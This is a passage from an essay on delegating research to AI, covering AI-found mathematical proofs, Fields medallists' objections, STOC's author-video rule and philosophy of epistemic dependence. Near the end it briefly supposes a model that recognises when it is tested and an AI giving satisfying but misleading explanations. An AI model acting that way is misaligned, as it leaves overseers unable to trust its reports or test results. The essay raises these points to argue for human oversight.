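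Kempe's mistake shows that readers can also think they understand an argument that is wrong. His proof was short enough for anyone to read in full, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years. So a principal who wants to understand the delegate's work still needs a separate check that it is correct.

### An algorithm that people tidied up

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose four towns A, B, C and D want to share a power grid, and the possible lines cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). One method is to keep adding the cheapest line that does not close a loop. This gives the lines A to B, B to C and C to D, at a total cost of 7.

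For a large network, sorting the lines by cost takes too long. Computer scientists wanted a method that runs in linear time, so that doubling the size of the network only doubles the work. They had one that used random choices, but the best known time for a method without randomness was proportional to

*n* α(*n*),

where *n* is the size of the network and α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

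In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had once spent about two years on the problem.

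Removing a factor this small makes little practical difference. Researchers cared about the problem because they wanted to know whether linear time was possible and what ideas it would take. An earlier result shows that people can have a useful answer without fully understanding it. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that was provably as fast, up to a constant factor, as any method that compares costs and doesn't use randomness, but nobody could say how fast that was. The new result implies that their method runs in linear time, so for 24 years people had a linear-time method without knowing it.

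The case is encouraging for delegation because three experts who had not found the main ideas could still understand them and explain them to others. But they already knew the subject well, and they had to simplify the proof themselves.

### Proofs that nobody has caught up with

Understanding may lag far behind when results arrive faster than experts can study them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with proofs checked in Lean, but that people seemed to understand almost none of the results yet. If each result took three experts a month to digest, all 372 would take 93 person-years.

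One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find better approximate answers than known methods give. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. The paper cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and used what she called "some alien craziness" in place of the mathematical codes that experts had expected. When she asked Astra to state one step clearly, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

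She still thought there was a lot to learn from the proof, and that a more natural one might exist. Her account dates from the first evening, so it describes only how the proof looked before anyone had studied it. People's first proofs of hard theorems are often ugly too.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had warned about this kind of mathematics in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems had been useful landmarks because a solution usually meant that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can do this, a solution is no longer a sign that anyone understands more.

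The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared receiving such results to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

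Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the suggestion that mathematicians who want understanding mainly to solve problems have the wrong priorities.

He did agree that people learn from working on a problem, even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that taking differences repeatedly always reduces *n*th powers to the constant *n*!, which did not prove the theorem. But when teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

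A principal who delegates a problem misses this kind of learning. They can study the finished answer, but not the failed attempts that would have taught them where else the method fails. Some of what researchers learn along the way is also tacit, so even a willing delegate might not be able to write it down.

### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make sure authors understand what they submit. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers do not want speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their work.

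STOC 2027 requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every submission, in which an author explains the results, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors must also sign their submissions, make them public and submit no more than five.

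Even with these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. The two previous conferences each had about 800, and the organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

A video is a modest test of understanding, because an author could memorize a script and nobody can interrupt to ask what would happen if an assumption were false. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time. A company with a few important safety decisions could spare that time. Before releasing a model, it could require a named person to explain the safety assessment to outside experts and answer their questions.

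### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig thought it can be reasonable to believe results without understanding them. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has the evidence. He added that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who insists on it will probably reach a worse conclusion than the expert.

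Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done all the work, and some of the authors could not have judged what others contributed. If knowing something required having all the evidence oneself, nobody would have known what the experiment had shown. Hardwig thought we must accept either that people can know things through others' evidence or that the group, rather than any individual, knows them.

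Aaronson recently had to rely on others in this way for a conjecture partly named after him. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, David Turturian, who works at a startup, used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but believed it was correct. The proof also existed in Lean, and a group of leading researchers had explained the result.

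Hardwig's argument supports delegation only if somebody at the end of the chain has good reasons. In the physics experiment, each part of the work had an author who understood it. With an automated alignment researcher, the AI may be the only one at the end of the chain. The principal then needs evidence that the AI's conclusions are reliable, and much of alignment research has no equivalent of Lean to provide it.

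### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Some questions a principal might ask an AI are moral, such as what people would want if they were wiser. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argued that a trustworthy answer isn't enough for such questions. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and realises that it may be wrong. Instead of thinking about it, Eleanor asks a friend she has reason to trust, who tells her it is.

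Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. To understand, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to think about similar cases. If somebody asked her about eating eggs, or meat grown in a laboratory, she would have to go back to her friend.

Hills thinks this understanding matters because it helps people reliably act well and justify themselves to others. She also thinks a good person acts for the reasons that make an action right, not just because someone recommended it.

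The point about good character seems less important when a mistake could be catastrophic. If a company followed an AI's advice and avoided a disaster, few people would mind that it had not fully understood the advice. Moral advice can also be valuable to someone who knows their own judgement is biased.

Being able to justify an answer matters more for a company than for Eleanor, because a company that acted on an AI's view of what humanity wants would be deciding for everyone. People who disagreed could reasonably ask the company for its reasons, and "the AI told us" would not help them find out whether the AI was wrong. The company would also struggle with new cases, as Eleanor did with eggs, unless it let the AI decide those too.

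### The case for a checked result

People use a lot of technology they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still do not completely understand how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that finding one's longitude was once a major scientific problem, and that GPS now lets anyone do it without expertise. He calls understanding partly a luxury, and says that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood.

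Gowers leads a group that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models now prove theorems without using what his group learned. Alignment researchers might similarly find a training method that reliably produces honest models long before anyone has a good theory of honesty. Refusing to use it until they understood it could lead to deaths if a less careful company released its own model in the meantime.

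How far this argument goes depends on how similar new cases are to old ones. If a method has worked *n* times without failing, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After 3,000 successes, *p* is about 0.1%. Doctors could learn a lot about aspirin this way, because one patient's body is much like another's. But the calculation holds only if the next case comes from the same population as the first 3,000. A method that has worked on 3,000 tasks with today's models might fail on a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

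### The case for understanding

Someone has to decide when a method is no longer safe to use, and that is much easier for a person who knows why it worked. The automated researchers' April experiment is a small example. Their method did not clearly improve Claude Sonnet 4, and the team could suggest why because it knew what the method relied on. Someone who knew only that the method had scored well on small models could not have predicted the failure or known what to change.

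The same applies to a safety assessment. If one of its assumptions failed, a list of conclusions marked "checked" would not help the company find the results that depended on that assumption.

The delegate could watch for such failures instead. The principal would then be handing over the decision as well as the research, and would have to trust the delegate to keep deciding well as conditions change. This may be reasonable after a long record of good decisions, but it is much riskier at the beginning, when the principal most needs to know whether to trust the delegate.

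A principal probably needs more than a result and a score, but doesn't need to understand every detail of the research. A pilot who couldn't design a wing still knows the speed below which the aircraft will stall and how to recover. The equivalent for an alignment method would be knowing which assumptions it depends on, how to test each one, and what would happen if it were false.

### Research that people cannot follow

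People may not gain even this partial understanding if the research becomes too strange. Automated researchers are useful partly because they may find ideas that people would not have considered, but people still need some way to tell whether those ideas are sound. In the April experiment, Anthropic's team could still interpret what its agents had done and why. But its report warned of an "alien science", because Anthropic expects that later models' ideas could be much harder to verify, or could go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. It therefore wants people to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

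Mathematics provides mixed evidence about how soon this might happen. Experts simplified the spanning tree algorithm, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture at first baffled an expert. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician who also responded to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, questions the assumption that AI's progress will stop at proving theorems. A model that can find a strange proof may also become good at explaining it, as Astra did to some extent for Moshkovitz.

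A misleading explanation is more dangerous in alignment than in mathematics. If an AI explains a Lean-checked proof badly, its reader is confused but the theorem is still true. In alignment, the explanation may be the main reason the principal believes the result. An AI that learned to give explanations people found satisfying could leave the principal as confident in a flawed argument as Kempe's readers were in his flawed proof of the four-color theorem.

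A company could test whether an explanation taught people anything by asking them to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Suppose a researcher studies an AI's account of why a training method works, then predicts whether it will succeed in each of 20 new settings, and it later succeeds in half of them. Someone who guessed would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. If researchers who had read the explanation did this well, and others who had seen only the earlier scores did not, the explanation probably gave its readers some understanding. The test would not cover settings too dangerous to try, and those matter most for superintelligence.

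Companies could also prefer methods that people can follow when the alternatives are no better. This would not have hurt performance in the April experiment, because the method the team described as alien scored lower than one that is easy to explain. The choice will be harder if the best methods are ones nobody understands, especially for a company that expects its competitors to use them.
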